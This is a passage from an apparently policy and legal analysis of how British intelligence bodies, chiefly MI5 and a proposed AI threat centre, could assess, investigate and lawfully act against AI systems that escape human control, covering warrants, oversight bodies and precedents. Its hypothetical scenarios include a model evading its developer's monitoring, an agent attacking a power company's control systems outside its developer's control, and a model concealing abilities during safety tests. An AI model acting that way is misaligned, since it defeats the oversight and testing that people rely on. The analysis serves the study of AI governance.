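Nobody can be sure that combining these reports would have stopped the attacks, and the important ones are much easier to pick out afterwards. RUSI's *New uses of intelligence needed to counter terrorism* compares such failures to accidents in which several defences fail, so strengthening only one gives too little protection. Almost six years after the attacks, the Congressional Research Service (2007) was still describing obstacles to cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

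The evidence on AI is at least as scattered. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach four weeks before the Australian government did. The best argument for a body like AITAC is that it could bring such evidence together.

### Overconfidence about Iraq

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It was based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), in which senior officials from the intelligence agencies and government departments agree on assessments for ministers. The dossier gave the impression that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons ready for use. The Butler Review concluded that before the war Iraq had no significant stocks fit for use, and perhaps none.

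The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), an edited text of the review, shows how the error developed. One of MI6's main informants was passing on what he had heard in his circle, and MI6 later withdrew another's reports as unreliable. The JIC warned in its own papers that the intelligence was limited, but the dossier left out many of these warnings. For example, it mentioned aluminium tubes that could have served a nuclear programme, but did not explain that they would have needed substantial re-engineering.

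Butler's committee found that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes and leaned towards the worst case, though it found no deliberate distortion. The later and much longer Iraq Inquiry warned that constant repetition of received wisdom can turn supposition into certainty. Analysts who failed to foresee the AI incidents of 2026 could overcorrect in the same way and begin to blame unexplained computer faults on rogue AI agents.

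### The case for one agreed assessment

The Butler Review contains evidence both for and against the "single version of the truth" that McCallum, as Constantin reports, wants from AITAC.

The evidence in favour is the agencies' success against A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who secretly sold nuclear technology to Libya and other countries. The review credits that success to a team of experts who worked together for years, and to an early decision to share all information at working level, however sensitive. It also judges that JTAC, one of the models for AITAC, was a success in its first year.

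On Iraq, the JIC's search for agreement hid doubts. Its papers contained no dissenting opinions, and members settled differences through careful phrasing. A busy minister could easily miss the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows". Brian Jones, who led the defence ministry's analysts of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, objected in writing that the dossier was too certain about chemical weapons. His superiors overruled him because of a secret report his team was not allowed to see, but Butler's committee thought he had been right.

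Recording dissent would not have been a complete remedy, because dissent helps only if someone with influence reads it, and dissenters can be wrong too. American intelligence agencies attach dissenting notes to their estimates, and the Carnegie Endowment points out that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq had an unusually high number. The presidential WMD Commission still found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

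Britain nevertheless changed its rules. The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its response to Butler, promised a permanent team to challenge JIC assessments. It also promised that when JIC members could not agree, the chairman would record the dissenting views in the assessment itself. Under the 2025 standards, analysts should also tell readers about significant disagreements between organisations that they cannot resolve.

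Taken literally, "a single version of the truth" would conflict with those rules. AITAC could instead send ministers a single document that stated the agreed facts and then set out the disagreement. If AISI thought a model likely to evade its developer's monitoring and the NCSC thought it unlikely, the paper could give both judgements and explain which assumption divided them. The two bodies might be tempted to compromise on "realistic possibility", even if neither believed it.

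## What a security service could lawfully do about an AI system or its developer

MI5 would not be entitled to look inside a model merely because it was confident that the model was escaping its developer's control. Its functions under the 1989 Act don't automatically give it the powers to carry them out. Later statutes expressly grant the most intrusive powers. Judges have held that the functions imply some other powers, and a case about informers who commit crimes shows how far those implied powers go.

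### The third direction case

MI5's informers inside terrorist groups sometimes have to break the law. Joining the IRA was an offence, even for someone who joined to report on it. From the early 1990s MI5 had internal guidelines under which officers could "authorise" an informer's crimes if they expected the benefit of his information to outweigh the harm. An authorisation gave nobody immunity from prosecution.

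In 2014 the prime minister, David Cameron, secretly directed a retired judge to check how MI5 was applying these guidelines. It was the third such direction, which gave the case its name. The campaign group Privacy International and the charity Reprieve began legal proceedings in June 2017, and the government published the direction the following March, according to Privacy International's *Third Direction challenge*. The 1989 Act does not mention informers, so the judges had to decide whether it gave MI5 the power to use informers who commit crimes.

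The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, split three to two in December 2019. The majority, Singh, Boyd and McLaughlin (2019), held that the Act implied the power. They applied a strict test, under which a power must be necessary for the statute to achieve its purpose, not just sensible or desirable. They thought the power was necessary because MI5 could not otherwise place an informer in a banned organisation. MI5 must also have been placing informers in such organisations in Northern Ireland when Parliament provided in 1989 that there should "continue" to be a Security Service.

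The two dissenters, Charles Flint and Graham Zellick, agreed that MI5 needed such informers but denied that this need gave it the power to authorise their crimes. Flint pointed out that the same Act set up warrants for entering property, with limits and independent review. He found it hard to understand why Parliament would regulate entry to property so carefully but leave the power to authorise crimes against people implied and without limits.

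In *Privacy International & Ors v Secretary of State & Ors* (March 2021), the Court of Appeal (Davis, Haddon-Cave and Dingemans) sided with the majority and rejected Zellick's view that section 1 only describes MI5's purposes. The judges reasoned that MI5 could not perform its functions without powers, so the Act must have confirmed the ones it already had.

The judges also distinguished a power, which is the legal ability to do something, from an immunity, which protects a person from liability for doing it. MI5 officers had the power to run an informer who committed crimes, but both they and the informer could still be prosecuted. The judges compared this with a case from 1971, when the law made no exception for fire engines at red lights. The courts in that case upheld a fire chief's order that in effect left drivers to decide whether to go through, although a driver who went through a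 red light could still be prosecuted.

The *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* became law eight days before the judgment. It expressly lets MI5 and other bodies authorise crimes by their informers, and it makes the authorised conduct lawful, which the guidelines had not done. The 2021 Act did not settle what the 1989 Act implies, so the Court of Appeal's reasoning on that question still matters wherever no later statute applies.

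Applied to AI, this reasoning supports ordinary work such as paying for tests of a model. But an officer who secretly copied files from a developer's server without a warrant would commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, even if Parliament gave MI5 a new function concerning AI. A power to order a company to stop training a model would also be hard to imply, because MI5 had no similar power before 1989 and can investigate without one.

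### From advice to hacking

The table runs roughly from the mildest means to the most intrusive.

| Means | Possible use | Whose agreement MI5 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protective security advice | Showing a developer how to guard its models' weights | Nobody's, but the company can ignore the advice |
| Staff vetting | Checking people who will handle secret material | The person's |
| Voluntary access | Examining a model and the records of what it did | The company's |
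| Human source | Learning from an employee what the company has not disclosed | The source's and an authorised MI5 officer's |
| Interception | Reading messages on their way to or from a model | A minister's and a judicial commissioner's |
| Equipment interference | Secretly copying records from the company's computers | A minister's and a judicial commissioner's |

The government vets few people at AI companies, because it mainly vets those who will see its own secrets. A developer can check its other recruits itself, but section 2 of the 1989 Act forbids MI5 to disclose information for use in decisions about someone's employment, except under provisions that the Secretary of State has approved. Vetting might reveal an engineer who is working for a foreign state, but it would not help with a model that has learned the wrong goal.

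MI5 would usually learn the most from voluntary access. The government's *Equipment interference code of practice (accessible)* (2018), since revised, explains that officers who enter a company's server with its informed consent do not commit a computer misuse offence, so they don't need a warrant. But, as with AISI's testing, the company decides what to show and can change its mind.

A human source could fill some of the gaps. An MI5 officer must authorise the use of a source, but no minister or judge has to approve it. MI5 could therefore recruit an informer inside an AI laboratory with less outside approval than it would need to copy the files on one engineer's laptop. If the informer had to open records that she had no permission to see, MI5 would also need to authorise the crime under the 2021 Act and notify a judicial commissioner.

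The rules on covert sources define a source as someone who uses a relationship "with a person". An officer who posed as a customer and questioned a chatbot might therefore not count as one, unless he was also deceiving the company's staff. Nobody appears to have tested the point.

### What a warrant requires

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* governs interception and equipment interference. Interception means obtaining the content of a communication while it is being sent. Equipment interference means obtaining information from a device by hacking into it or handling it. MI5 would need an interception warrant to read customers' conversations with a chatbot as they typed them, and an equipment interference warrant to obtain past conversations stored on a server. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, or between two things, so it should cover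 one AI agent's instructions to another.

A UK intelligence service needs an equipment interference warrant to hack a computer if the hacking would otherwise be a computer misuse offence and has a connection with the British Islands. Under section 13 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, hacking has that connection if officers do it from within the British Islands. GCHQ would therefore need a warrant to hack a Californian laboratory's computers from its offices in Cheltenham.

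An interception warrant relates to people, organisations or premises. An equipment interference warrant may relate to those who own or use the equipment, to equipment in a particular location, or to equipment used for a particular activity.

*Necessity* means the minister must consider the warrant necessary on one of three grounds: national security, preventing or detecting serious crime, or the country's economic well-being. The economic ground applies only where national security is also involved, and only to information about the acts or intentions of people outside the British Islands. *Proportionality* means the intrusion must not be excessive for its purpose. Copying every conversation on a popular chatbot to find one faulty instruction would probably fail this test, however serious the fault.

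The Act has extra safeguards for MPs' communications, lawyers' advice to clients and journalists' sources. It has no comparable protection for trade secrets, so an AI company can't deny MI5 access merely because its models are commercially valuable.

The Home Secretary or another Secretary of State must personally decide whether to issue the warrant. A judicial commissioner then reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate, applying the principles courts use in judicial review. In practice, the commissioner considers whether the minister could properly have reached that conclusion, taking particular care where privacy is at stake, rather than making the decision afresh. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the head of the commissioners to decide. An approved warrant lasts six months, and the minister can renew it with a commissioner's agreement.

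In an urgent case, officers can begin on the minister's decision alone, but a commissioner must rule on it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses approval, the officers must stop as soon as they reasonably can, and the commissioner may order them to destroy what they obtained.

Ministers called this arrangement a "double lock" in a written statement to UK Parliament (2025). It is fairly new. In *Director General speaks on terrorism, technology and oversight*, MI5's then head, Parker (2015), described the earlier system, in which a minister authorised each warrant and judges inspected the process separately.

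### A warrant with no suspect

Suppose a British electricity company finds somebody has been probing its control systems. GCHQ traces the attempts to a data centre in Leeds, where a British developer is running a new model. The pattern of the attempts suggests the model is acting outside its developer's control. MI5 has no reason to suspect any employee, criminal or foreign state, but wants the model's records.

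The lack of a suspect may not prevent MI5 from obtaining a warrant. Section 101 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows a warrant for "equipment in a particular location", which would cover the servers in Leeds. The warrant would have to describe the location, the type of equipment and what officers may do to it, but it would not have to name a person. MI5 could also name the developer as the organisation that owns the servers, since the section does not require an owner to be under suspicion. This reading follows the wording of the section, but no published decision appears to apply these provisions to an AI system acting on its own.

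MI5 would have to justify a warrant on national security grounds. The developer is in Britain, so the economic ground is unlikely to help. The crime ground is doubtful, because software cannot be guilty of an offence and MI5 doesn't suspect a human of one. A danger to the power grid could well satisfy a Home Secretary and a commissioner, given how broadly judges read "national security" in the *Rehman* case. Whether they would accept a danger that nobody intends is untested. They would be much less likely to approve a warrant if the model had only sent some odd emails.

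MI5 would find it hardest to explain why it had not asked the company. Section 2 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires ministers and commissioners to consider whether "other less intrusive means" could reasonably achieve the same result. The developer's engineers have the records, understand them better than MI5 would and can switch the model off. They presumably also want to prevent it from attacking power stations. If MI5 could probably get everything it needs by asking them, a minister would struggle to justify secret entry as necessary.

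The duty is only to consider the milder option, and the Act allows national security to be weighed against it. MI5 might have good reason to reject that option. For example, the company might already have refused, or given a false account of an earlier incident, or it might be unreachable at night while the attacks get worse.

A more unusual argument for secrecy would be that the model can read the company's email and might hide evidence once staff began to discuss the inquiry. That is a reason to send two officers to Leeds to speak to the chief executive in person, but only a weak reason to hack into the servers. MI5 would have a much stronger case for secrecy if it feared that the managers themselves would delete the records, but then the case would no longer be one without a suspect.

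If a telecommunications operator refuses to cooperate, MI5 can serve it with a warrant instead of hacking it secretly. The operator must then take reasonably practicable steps to help. The *Equipment interference code of practice (accessible)* interprets "telecommunications operator" to include providers of web-based email and cloud services, as well as websites to the extent that they provide a messaging service. A developer with a public chatbot might qualify. One that ran its model only for internal research would have a better argument that it did not. The courts do not appear to have considered either case.

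The records would also contain customers' private conversations with the model. A proportionate warrant would therefore be limited, as far as possible, to the commands the model sent to other computers and the instructions that led to them.

### Switching the model off

If MI5 wanted to disable the model rather than read its records, an equipment interference warrant would not be enough, because the purpose of such a warrant must be to obtain information. The code gives the example of officers who disable a security camera and happen to acquire some of its footage. Because they only want to disable the camera, they need a property warrant under the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

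Under section 5 of that Act, a minister can authorise interference with property if it would help MI5 carry out its functions, is proportionate, and is necessary given the other means available. The minister does not need a judicial commissioner's approval. MI5 could therefore need two approvals to read the model's records secretly but only one to shut the model down. Parliament designed the stricter procedure to protect private information, which shutting down a model does not reveal. But a customer that depends on the model, such as a hospital, could suffer far more from a sudden shutdown than from an officer reading its logs.

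A property warrant has limits too. In January 2021 the High Court held, in another case brought by Privacy International, that section 5 does not allow general warrants, so the wording must be specific enough to show which property is covered. A warrant for the servers in Leeds should meet that test, but one for "any computer on which the model may be running" probably would not. If the model had copied itself abroad, MI5 would need help from MI6, GCHQ or a foreign government. There is no public record of a British minister using section 5 to stop an AI system, and the obvious alternative would again be to ask the developer to stop it.

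### The American and Canadian tests

To monitor communications under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI normally has to show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or an "agent of a foreign power". Foreign powers include governments and international terrorist groups. Neither an American company nor its model acting by itself is a foreign power or an agent of one, so if the Leeds case happened in Ohio, the FBI could not meet this requirement.

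The requirement to connect a target to a foreign power has caused difficulty before. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minnesota wanted to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they had arrested, but headquarters did not think they could make that connection. Congress changed the law in 2004 to cover foreign terrorists with no known ties to a group, then let the change lapse in 2020. That exception still required a human target. The FBI could examine a model with its developer's consent. It could also ask an ordinary court for a search warrant. The owner of the property would not have to be a suspect, but the FBI would need probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

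Canadian law is more explicit than British law about action to stop a threat. Since 2015 CSIS has been able to take *threat reduction measures*, which are steps to weaken a threat rather than just report on it. CSIS must have reasonable grounds to believe that an activity threatens Canada's security, a higher standard than the suspicion it needs to investigate. The measure must be reasonable and proportionate, and CSIS has to consult other federal bodies about whether they could deal with the threat instead.

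A Federal Court judge must approve any CSIS measure that would limit someone's constitutional rights or otherwise break Canadian law. The judge may authorise measures such as disrupting communications and degrading or destroying equipment, so CSIS could in principle disable a server. It may not detain anyone, or cause serious damage to property if that would endanger a person's safety.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) may act against a threat only if its statute lists that kind of threat. A judge could therefore let CSIS disable a model that a foreign intelligence service had directed to attack the Canadian power grid, but probably not one that had attacked the grid without anyone directing it to.

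### Licences, recalls and emergencies

None of these powers lets a security service license a model, set safety standards for it, fine its developer or order a recall. A warrant authorises specific acts for a limited time. It could let MI5 disable one company's servers, but it could not bar the company from restarting the model on new servers or stop a competitor from releasing a similar model.

Britain's existing regulators can act on AI within their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, can have dangerous diagnostic software withdrawn, and the data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data. Neither could order a model withdrawn simply because it might escape human control, and Britain has no body with powers over general-purpose AI like those of the European Commission or China's internet regulator.

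In an extreme case, ministers might turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life or disruption of the energy supply, whether or not anyone intended it. The regulations can prohibit activities and let officials confiscate or destroy property, so they could probably require a developer to shut down a model nationwide. Ministers would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations would lapse after thirty days at most, or within about a week if Parliament did not approve them. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and nobody has tested them on an AI system.

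## How mandates are set, changed and reviewed

MI5 might do nothing about AI even if it had a lawful function and every warrant it needed, because someone has to decide that the work matters more than the next terrorism lead. Ministers, officials and MI5's own managers share such decisions and make most of them in private. Other bodies check afterwards whether MI5 obeyed the law. Unlike some of its allies, Britain has no law requiring regular reviews of whether MI5 has been given the right job.

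### From the statute to daily work

The Home Secretary has authority over MI5 within the limits set by the 1989 Act, but the director general controls its operations and must ensure that it does nothing to further the interests of a political party. A Home Secretary may therefore tell the director general that AI deserves more attention, but may not have him investigate a developer for giving money to the opposition. The director general reports on MI5's work to the prime minister and the Home Secretary every year.

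Ministers agree the government's intelligence priorities in the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs. Officials then turn the priorities into detailed requirements, mainly for MI6 and GCHQ. MI5 chooses more of its own work, because much of that work begins with a lead about somebody in Britain. Before the council began in 2010, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses threats for ministers, also drew up the yearly list of requirements for them to approve. The government does not publish the current list or a timetable for revising it.

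The National Security Risk Assessment is a guide to preparing for emergencies and doesn't direct MI5's work. But the government gives each risk a lead department, which must plan for it and may ask the intelligence agencies for help. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and non-malicious ones over five. If they classified a power cut caused by an AI agent as an accident, they would look further ahead, but the lead department would probably have few links to MI5.

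Funding also limits the agencies. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ share a budget called the Single Intelligence Account, and the Treasury sets its total in multi-year spending reviews. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) puts the account at £4.49 billion for 2022–23, of which the agencies and the officials who manage it spent £4.36 billion. The published report leaves out each agency's share because an adversary could use it to work out where the agencies concentrate their effort.

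In March 2023, MI5 had about 5,400 staff and devoted 17 per cent of its effort to Northern Ireland-related terrorism, 54 per cent to other terrorism and 29 per cent to hostile states. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so any work on AI fell within those categories. The director general and his managers have a good deal of freedom within these totals. They decide which leads to follow each week, and they could move ten analysts to AI without a vote or an announcement.

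### Where AI appears in published priorities

The committee's report also summarises the intelligence agencies' view of threats to Britain between April 2023 and March 2025. AI appears only under cyberattacks. Many states and criminals were already using it to make attacks more frequent and more damaging, and the agencies expected it to make fraudulent messages harder to spot. The summary doesn't mention AI systems acting outside human control.

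The 2023 National Risk Register briefly covered AI among the "chronic" risks, which build up slowly and so don't get entries of their own. It gave disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of the harm AI might do. The government has since published a separate analysis of chronic risks. Classing AI as a chronic risk may suit a gradual loss of control, as in the example of banks that can no longer lend without AI, but an agent that breaks into a power company overnight is an acute emergency.

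The National Intelligence Priorities Framework sets out American intelligence priorities. The Director of National Intelligence manages it for the president and normally revises it at least once a year. It is a classified grid that pairs subjects, such as weapons programmes, with countries and groups, and ranks each pair. In a 2024 memorandum on AI, President Biden told officials to review the framework so that it would better cover foreign threats to the American AI industry. President Trump's replacement for that memorandum also makes foreign AI that poses a threat a priority for the Director. A Chinese laboratory fits easily into the grid, but an agent that escapes from a San Francisco laboratory with nobody directing it doesn't, because there is no country or group to pair it with.

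Canada is more open than Britain, where the public cannot see whether loss of control of AI is an intelligence priority. Canada's cabinet sets intelligence priorities every two years, and ministers then issue directions to CSIS and the other agencies. The government published the priorities for the first time in September 2024. They are broad subjects such as foreign interference, cyber threats and violent extremism, and they do not include loss of control of AI. Anyone can see that omission and write to an MP about it.

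### What the reviewers can see and order

Three British bodies do most of the checking.

| Body | Members | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Nine MPs and peers | The policies, spending, administration and past operations of the agencies; current operations only if ministers agree | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | A senior judge, supported by other judges and inspectors | Any records needed to check the use of covert powers | Refusal of a warrant and, in some cases, destruction of material; otherwise the commissioner recommends changes and reports to the prime minister |
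| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Judges and senior lawyers | Secret evidence relevant to a complaint | Compensation, cancellation of warrants and destruction of records |

The prime minister nominates the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. The committee can't publish a report until the prime minister has checked it for secrets, and it marks every deletion with asterisks. In a July 2025 statement, the committee said it could require information about everything except current operations, and had seen information about some of those with ministers' agreement. It can't make witnesses attend or punish people who mislead it. When asked in 2026 whether the government would give the committee those powers, the minister Dan Jarvis answered that the 2013 law on the committee was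 designed to provide the necessary access (Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*).

The commissioner's inspectors visit MI5 whether or not anybody has complained, but the tribunal acts only on a complaint, and people rarely know that MI5 has been watching them. Those who do find out can bring a case and win. Scottish Legal News' *Former BBC journalist awarded £20,000 over unlawful MI5 surveillance* reports the tribunal's award to Vincent Kearney, whose communications data MI5 and the Police Service of Northern Ireland had unlawfully obtained over several years.

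Companies can use the tribunal too. Apple and a group of campaigners challenged the Home Secretary's power to issue a "technical capability notice", which orders a company to maintain the means of giving the authorities access to data. The government wouldn't say whether Apple had received one. The tribunal heard the argument over this secrecy in three parts (judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). All the parties attended the open part, but the tribunal excluded the campaigners from the private part, and both the campaigners and Apple from the closed part. A barrister working for the tribunal argued on behalf of whoever was excluded. The judges published only one of their three judgments.

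An AI developer that challenged a warrant could expect similar treatment, and might lose because of evidence it never saw. But the tribunal doesn't always grant the government the secrecy it wants. In 2025 it refused to hide that Apple was the claimant.

### Who oversees AITAC and AISI

AITAC is part of MI5, so the committee can examine its policies, budget and work. The other two bodies may have little to do with it. The commissioner mainly checks the use of covert powers, and AITAC could write an assessment from published research and AISI's tests without using any. The tribunal would hear a case about AITAC only if the centre harmed someone who knew enough to complain.

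The committee oversees seven organisations: MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, two Cabinet Office units and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group. AISI belongs to the science department, which isn't one of the seven, and neither is the National Crime Agency. Of the three bodies that lend experts to AITAC, the committee covers only the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

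The Intelligence and Security Committee maintains that it may oversee all intelligence and security work in government, and that the list in its memorandum of understanding with the prime minister is not exhaustive. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gives this position little support, because it lets the committee examine such activities outside the three agencies "as are set out in" that memorandum. In July 2012, while Parliament was considering the bill, ministers promised that the committee would oversee substantively all of central government's intelligence and security work. In January 2013 they described the memorandum as easy to update. Twelve years after the memorandum was published, ministers still hadn't revised it, although a letter had added the National Cyber Force in 2020.

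AISI answers to Parliament through the science department. A minister told Parliament in a March 2026 answer that it works with "the national security community". The Commons committee that covers science, however, can't routinely read secret papers. If AISI's testers told AITAC that a model was hiding its abilities, and AITAC told ministers not to worry, the Intelligence and Security Committee could ask MI5 for AITAC's assessment and for whatever AISI had sent AITAC. But it couldn't require AISI to explain how it had tested the model or what it had left out.

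This gap has a precedent. The Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers of AI companies, moved to the Cabinet Office, where the committee oversees the unit's parent body. But the Commons business committee, which doesn't have routine access to classified information, kept responsibility for scrutinising the unit.

### Staff, money and independence

In 2013 ministers agreed that the committee should have about fifteen staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine staff and £1.43 million. Over the same period the Homeland Security Group grew from about 500 people to 1,229, and annual spending by the organisations the committee oversees rose by £3 billion. The committee says it also needs technical experts but has been unable to hire them. It would need one to question AITAC about how a test of an AI model can mislead.

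The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff and contains two of the units they help to oversee. The committee complained in its annual report of "continued interference" by the Cabinet Office, and said that the problems with staff and governance had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. It wants an independent office, which would probably require amending the 2013 Act.

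The committee also had no members for more than six months in 2024. Its previous members lost their seats on it when Parliament dissolved at the end of May, and Parliament didn't appoint new ones until 16 December. A decision to widen AITAC's remit during such a gap would not have been scrutinised by Parliament in secret.

In April 2026, Jarvis said in another answer that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in money and staff that the committee wanted, but an MP was still asking that month whether ministers had updated the memorandum. The committee also now reviews papers about Lord Mandelson that the Commons has ordered the government to publish, to judge whether parts should stay secret. The Cabinet Office's permanent secretary warned the committee's chair in a letter that more papers were coming (Little, 2026).

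### Beth v the Security Service

A long-running case shows how the reviewers perform when MI5 gives them false information. The man the courts call X was a right-wing extremist and an MI5 informer. The BBC found that he had abused two former partners. One of them, known as Beth, said he used his work for MI5 to terrorise her.

The attorney general went to the High Court in early 2022 to stop the BBC from naming X. An MI5 witness told the judges that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informers are. This was untrue, because an MI5 officer had already told a BBC journalist that X was an informer. MI5 repeated the false account to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where Beth was suing it, and to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

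IPCO had nearly discovered the truth. Its inspectors examined MI5's handling of X in 2022, found significant failings and made MI5 correct them. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, an early draft of their report contradicted what MI5 had told the court. MI5 assured the inspectors that they were mistaken, and the final version no longer contradicted MI5's account.

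The falsehood came out in February 2025 because the BBC had been on the other end of the conversation and could prove it. MI5 then investigated itself, and in July three senior judges found its explanations unsatisfactory. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* quotes their impression that the truth had to be "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5". The High Court's judgment in *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025) led to a new inquiry, which then prime minister Keir Starmer formally ordered that September. Starmer noted in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025) that MI5 had misled both courts, the commissioner and the security-cleared barristers known as special advocates.

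The tribunal also wanted the commissioner to investigate before it considered whether anyone was in contempt of court. According to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025), the tribunal called for unannounced inspections in future cases to test whether public bodies are telling the truth. This is much the same remedy as testing an AI model without warning.

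IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings that Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, reported in July 2026. The officer who had spoken to the BBC knew throughout what he had done and did not report it, and other people in MI5 also knew. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions, and MI5's lawyers had assumed, without checking, that the officers who supplied information for the witness statements understood their duty to be candid. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said such failings "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

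MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation in 2026 to settle her claim. According to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026), the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight. McCallum began a programme of changes that the commissioner is monitoring. But on 3 November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its head or any officer would not be in the public interest. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the judges left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors.

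In *Spies and judges*, the lawyer David Allen Green finds several of the court's reasons weak. The judges worried that a fine would take money from the fight against terrorism, but Green points out that courts fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. He thinks the judges had a better point when they said that a court can't simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings. He doubts that prosecutors, who must also consider the public interest, will now reach a different view from the judges.

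Review eventually established what had happened and made MI5 change how it works. But it took four and a half years from the false statement to Goldring's report, and it depended on an outsider with its own evidence. The inspectors accepted MI5's word even though they had a right of access and a draft that pointed to the correct conclusion. If AITAC gave the committee a misleading account of a dangerous model, the developer or AISI might be able to contradict it, but only if they learned what AITAC had said.

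### Reviewing the mandate itself

These inquiries all examined whether MI5 had told the truth and followed the rules, but none had to consider whether it should be recruiting informers among right-wing extremists at all. A service can obey its mandate even when the mandate leaves out a serious danger or covers something the police would handle better. Judges and inspectors are well placed to notice when a service breaks the rules, but deciding what it should do is a political choice, and someone has to raise the question.

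The committee sometimes comments on how the intelligence agencies interpret their mandates. Its 2023 report on China found that, until recently, the agencies had not even recognised that they had a responsibility for countering Chinese interference in Britain, because they concentrated on covert activity. The committee thought the agencies had interpreted their job too narrowly, although they had broken no law, and that other departments lacked the expertise to do the rest. A future committee could make the same criticism about AI, or the opposite one, that MI5 had taken on a regulator's work.

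Other countries hold such reviews on a schedule. Australia has commissioned an independent review of its intelligence agencies every five to seven years since 2004. Heather Smith and Richard Maude carried out the 2024 review, and the government published a version of it in March 2025. They treated technology, including AI, mainly as something adversaries were exploiting and Australian agencies needed to adopt faster. Fifteen months after publication, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The next review isn't due until about 2030 on the usual timetable, so a fixed schedule can be slow for a technology that changes every few months.

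In Canada, a 2024 law requires Parliament to review the CSIS Act every five years, so the first of these reviews is due in about 2029. The original Act provided for a single review after five years. The committee that conducted it made over a hundred recommendations in 1990, but the government accepted few. Reviewers elsewhere have also had mixed success. In New Zealand, Michael Cullen and Patsy Reddy reviewed the country's intelligence law in 2016 and proposed a definition of "national security", but Parliament left it out of the 2017 Act.

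Britain has no scheduled review of the 1989 Act, which sets out MI5's functions. The Home Office had to report on the Investigatory Powers Act, and did so in 2023, but that Act covers MI5's powers. Anyone who thinks MI5's functions are wrong has to persuade the committee to take an interest or persuade ministers to change them.

### Two ways loss of control could enter MI5's remit

Suppose AISI finds that a model from a London developer conceals some of its abilities during tests. Nobody suspects the company's staff of anything. MI5 wants to learn more, and its lawyers have to say whether the 1989 Act allows it.

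They might advise that it does, since a real possibility of harm to the country was enough in the *Rehman* case. If the director general accepted the advice and the Home Secretary agreed, MI5 could change its internal guidance the same day without anyone having to tell Parliament.

Very few people would know about this reinterpretation. The committee oversees MI5's policies and could ask for the new guidance, but only if it suspected that the guidance existed. It might not be shown the legal advice either. When it examined the 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, ministers withheld the legal advice on the strike. A judicial commissioner would learn of the new reading if MI5 relied on it in a warrant application, and could refuse to approve the warrant. But MI5 might begin by asking the company for help or recruiting one of its engineers,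 and neither needs a commissioner's approval in advance. If the company found out about the reinterpretation, it could complain to the tribunal that MI5 had gone beyond its functions.

MI5 has previously relied on an obscure reading of the law for years. From 2005 it used a vaguely worded section of the Telecommunications Act 1984 to collect records of telephone calls in bulk, and the government admitted this in November 2015. In 2016 the tribunal held that the collection had breached the right to privacy until that admission, partly because the public could not have known about it. That case concerned MI5's powers, but a secret reading of its functions would be just as hard to discover.

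The other route is an amendment. The Home Office would publish a bill that added, for example, a function of assessing AI systems that people may be unable to control. Developers, campaigners and rival departments could read the clause and object before it took effect. MPs and peers could try to limit it, perhaps by allowing MI5 to study such systems but not to use covert powers against them, or by insisting that the committee oversee AISI's part in the work.

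While Parliament was considering the National Security Act 2023, the opposition wanted ministers to update the committee's memorandum if the new law created teams that the committee didn't oversee. The government resisted, then offered a weaker version that only required it to consider an update. The Act took about fourteen months to pass. A government with a large majority will usually get most of what it wants, although the House of Lords can delay a bill for about a year.

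An emergency would leave much less time. In July 2014 Parliament took four days to pass a law on retaining communications data. If an AI agent shut down part of the power grid and ministers introduced an AI bill the following week, MPs would probably approve a broad clause with little scrutiny.

| | Reinterpretation | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | MI5's director general, on legal advice, with the Home Secretary | Parliament, usually on the government's proposal |
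| Who knows at the outset | A few officials and ministers | Anyone who reads the bill |
| Who can stop it | The Home Secretary; a judicial commissioner, for a particular warrant | The House of Commons; the Lords can delay it |
| Who else can object | The committee, or an affected person or company, if they find out | Anybody |
| How a later government reverses it | With new internal guidance | With another Act |

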